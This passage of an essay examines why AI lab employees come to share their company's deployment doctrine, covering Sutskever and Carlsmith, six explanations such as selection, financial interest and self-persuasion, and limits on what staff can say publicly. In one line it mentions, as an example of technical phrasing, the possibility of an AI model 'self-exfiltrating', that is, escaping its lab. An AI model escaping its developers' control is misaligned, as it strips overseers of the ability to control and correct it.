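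Sutskever clearly moved toward OpenAI's position on claim A. He agreed with OpenAI on claim B in 2025, but there is no evidence that he had changed his mind, because nothing he said in 2024 ruled out releasing a superintelligence gradually once SSI had built it.

Sutskever had moved very little on claim C, if at all. The case that he moved depends on two doubtful readings. SSI's original plan implies that a lab can make AI safe without public use, but Sutskever did not say so. In 2025 he compared a new superintelligence to a bright 15-year-old who would still have to learn each job by trial and error. He was describing how an AI learns about the world, but OpenAI's claim is about how a lab learns about its AI. Patel put OpenAI's argument to him directly, saying that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them, found failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied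 that SSI would release its system gradually in any case, and did not say whether he agreed.

His company's actions show no movement on claim A either. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) notes that SSI had not released a model, product or paper in more than two years, and gives it an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026.

### Carlsmith wrote down his doubts first

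Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research on how much danger advanced AI might pose. On 3 November 2025, shortly before he started at Anthropic, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), a long explanation of why he was going and what worried him about it. It contains the most detailed statement of doubt that anyone in the table made before taking a job.

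He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He did not believe that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try with current knowledge. He saw only one viable justification for trying, which was that someone else would do it anyway, and all three deployment doctrines rest on that same premise.

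He still thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. Much of the good he had in mind was part of the race to the top, such as setting an example for the industry, sharing research and supporting sensible regulation. But he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing these things at serious cost to its business. He thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

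Carlsmith also expected the job to put pressure on his judgement. He described people as "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they easily absorb the beliefs of those around them, and he worried that a lab could be an echo chamber. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, but he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his new colleagues, because his colleagues might be right. If he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

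This is a sensible position, but it makes any later change in his views hard to interpret. If Carlsmith decides in two years that Anthropic's plan is adequate, he may have learned something from working there, or the company may have worn him down, and he might not be able to tell which. His post at least gives readers something to compare his later views with. Forethought's short profile *Joe Carlsmith* says he works on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should think and behave. He has not yet published anything comparable about whether his view of Anthropic has changed.

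### Six explanations

People at a lab can end up agreeing with its doctrine for several reasons, and each of these predicts something slightly different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Selection | People agree before they join, and those who stop agreeing leave |
| Authorship | The people who wrote the doctrine agree with it most closely, from the start |
| New evidence | Views change after an identifiable event or result, including among outsiders with nothing to gain |
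| Limits on speech | People say different things in private, or once they have left |
| Financial interest | People with more to lose defend the company more, and soften when their stake shrinks |
| Self-persuasion | People who argue for the doctrine most often move furthest, and keep the belief after they leave |

Selection probably explains a lot. Carlsmith said he felt better about joining Anthropic than he would have about joining some of its competitors, because its attitude to safety was closer to his own. Departures have a similar effect. Besides Leike and Sutskever, Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers, including John Schulman, who had left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, told the magazine that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained.

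Suppose that half of those 30 had doubted OpenAI's approach, and that 12 of the 14 who left were doubters. Support within the group would have risen from 50% to 81% without anyone changing their mind. The real proportions are unknown, and not everyone left in protest. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. But departures can make a lab's staff sound much more united, and an outsider could easily think that people had been persuaded.

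Clark, Brundage, Karnofsky and Amodei helped write the policies they defended, which accounts for much of the agreement in the first table. But it doesn't explain why authors later change their minds, as Clark did about GPT-2.

New evidence best explains the changes in 2026. Amodei, Hubinger and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki all called for some kind of slowdown or limit in the months after the Hugging Face break-in. They worked for competing companies, and the break-in worried outside evaluators too. The explanation fits Sutskever less well. He said he had changed his mind over the past year, but he did not name an event that had convinced him, and his argument, about human imagination, was one he could have made just as easily in 2024.

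### What an employee can say in public

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described the limits on what staff can say publicly in an online discussion after he had given a long podcast interview in 2025. He was giving his general understanding of large companies, not quoting Google's rules. He thought that companies let employees speak to journalists and podcasters if they take care to avoid causing embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often insist on a right to edit podcast interviews, and hosts have reason to agree because they want to interview others from the same lab.

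He said that an employee who breaks this understanding usually stops getting permission to give interviews. He thought the company might fire someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts against instructions and made inflammatory remarks, but would probably not notice an obscure post. He considered speaking to the media without permission a much bigger problem than posting something controversial that happened to spread.

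In interviews, Nanda said only things he believed and avoided subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. Researchers can also make a point less quotable by using technical language, such as saying that a model might "self-exfiltrate" where a journalist would say it might escape. Nanda told readers to assume that anyone representing a large company in front of a big audience is not fully speaking their mind. He regretted that viewers of his own interview might draw some wrong conclusions from it.

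The person he was arguing with thought this did real harm, because the public might conclude that scientists have things under control if alignment researchers discuss their work cheerfully and never mention that they would rather the race stopped. He suggested that they say so briefly in every interview, and that they resign and explain why if their lab would not let them. He noted that Hubinger seemed able to say such things and keep his job at Anthropic.

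Nanda replied that media appearances were a small part of his influence, and that a cautious press office was weak evidence of how the rest of a company made decisions. He may be right about his own impact, but the critic has the better argument about what the public hears. Labs cite their alignment research when they defend building dangerous technology, so it matters whether the researchers think that defence is good enough.

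The rules on what staff can publish differ between companies and even between employees. Carlsmith negotiated his before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can publish his other views on AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells its communications staff what he plans to write. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted.

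A friendly or silent departure from OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence of what the person thought. As Hetzner recounts, it emerged that month that departing employees had to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his wealth. OpenAI then said that it would not take anyone's shares, and released most former staff from the agreement. Sutskever posted his warm farewell days before the terms became public, and it isn't clear whether they applied to him.

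Podcast interviews therefore probably make staff look closer to the official framing than they are. Some other kinds of statement are more informative. Leike's resignation, the comments on the July 2026 statement and the anonymous interviews that Axios published that November all showed more disagreement than staff usually express on podcasts, though people with strong complaints are also the most likely to speak up in these ways.

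### Money and self-persuasion

Most lab employees own shares in their company, and a decision to delay a model or stop competing could make those shares worth much less. A commenter asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares when his job might require him to judge whether Claude was safe to release. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real and could affect what people believed as well as what they were willing to do. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, but said he might change his mind as he learned more about his role. He also planned to make sure he could afford to leave.

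Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that he rarely thought about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee accepted this, but said he was much more worried about being influenced by his social surroundings, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being an insider. If he is right, paying safety staff only in cash would remove less bias than one might expect. Promising shares to charity doesn't remove the bias from owning them, because a donor who wants to do good still wants the shares to be valuable.

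It is hard to test whether financial interest shaped the positions of the people in the first table, because it mostly predicts the same things as selection. Someone who admires a company is more likely to join it and to own part of it. Leike gave up a senior job at OpenAI but took one at a competitor whose value was rising quickly. Kokotajlo is a better test because he spoke freely even though he expected to lose a lot of money by doing so. His case shows that money does not decide everyone's position, but it is little evidence about people who stayed.

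The last explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe something because they have argued for it. Psychologists have found the effect many times but disagree about its cause. In 1954 Irving Janis and Bert King reported that students who gave a talk in favour of a position tended to move toward it more than students who only listened. Five years later, Leon Festinger and a colleague paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task had been enjoyable, and those who got $1 later rated the task more highly. Festinger argued that people feel uncomfortable when they say something they don't believe without a good outside reason, and that they reduce the discomfort by changing the belief. In 2024 David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues tested a later version of this experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against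 their own view after being told they could refuse, some had to write one, and others wrote about something neutral. Those who argued against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than those who wrote the neutral essay. Being free to refuse made no significant difference, although Festinger's theory predicts that it should produce more change. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele reported a similar effect in 2022 among experienced debaters, who became more likely to believe facts that supported the side they had been randomly assigned, even after an hour of hearing both sides.

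The debating study comes closest to the situation of a lab employee preparing for an interview. But the debaters had not chosen their side, and the researchers measured their beliefs within hours. Lab staff choose their employer and usually argue for something they already believe, so self-persuasion would mostly make them more certain. That added certainty would be hard to see in public statements, because someone who is 70% confident in a policy can sound much the same defending it as someone who is 90% confident.

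The cases in the first table provide little evidence that arguing for a doctrine has a large, lasting effect on what people believe. In 2024, Clark no longer thought that OpenAI had had enough evidence for its warnings about GPT-2. Hubinger readily accepted the end of conditions he had forcefully defended. Sutskever became more sympathetic to gradual release while at a company that had promised not to practise it. Brundage fits best, since he was still defending the GPT-2 release six years later, but he had held similar views before he joined OpenAI and may simply have been right.

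Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether lab employees' views change after they join, or of how closely their public statements follow company documents. Toby Shevlane's interviews are among the closest to one, but he was studying how the field controls access to its work. To do one properly, researchers would need to include ordinary employees as well as famous ones, settle the wording of each official claim before reading anyone's statements, and have at least two people independently compare the statements with the claims. They would also need to follow similar researchers outside the labs. If both groups changed their minds at the same time, new evidence would be the most likely reason, but if only the employees did, something about working at a lab would have to explain it. Private surveys would also let staff give opinions that their employers would not want them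 to express in public.
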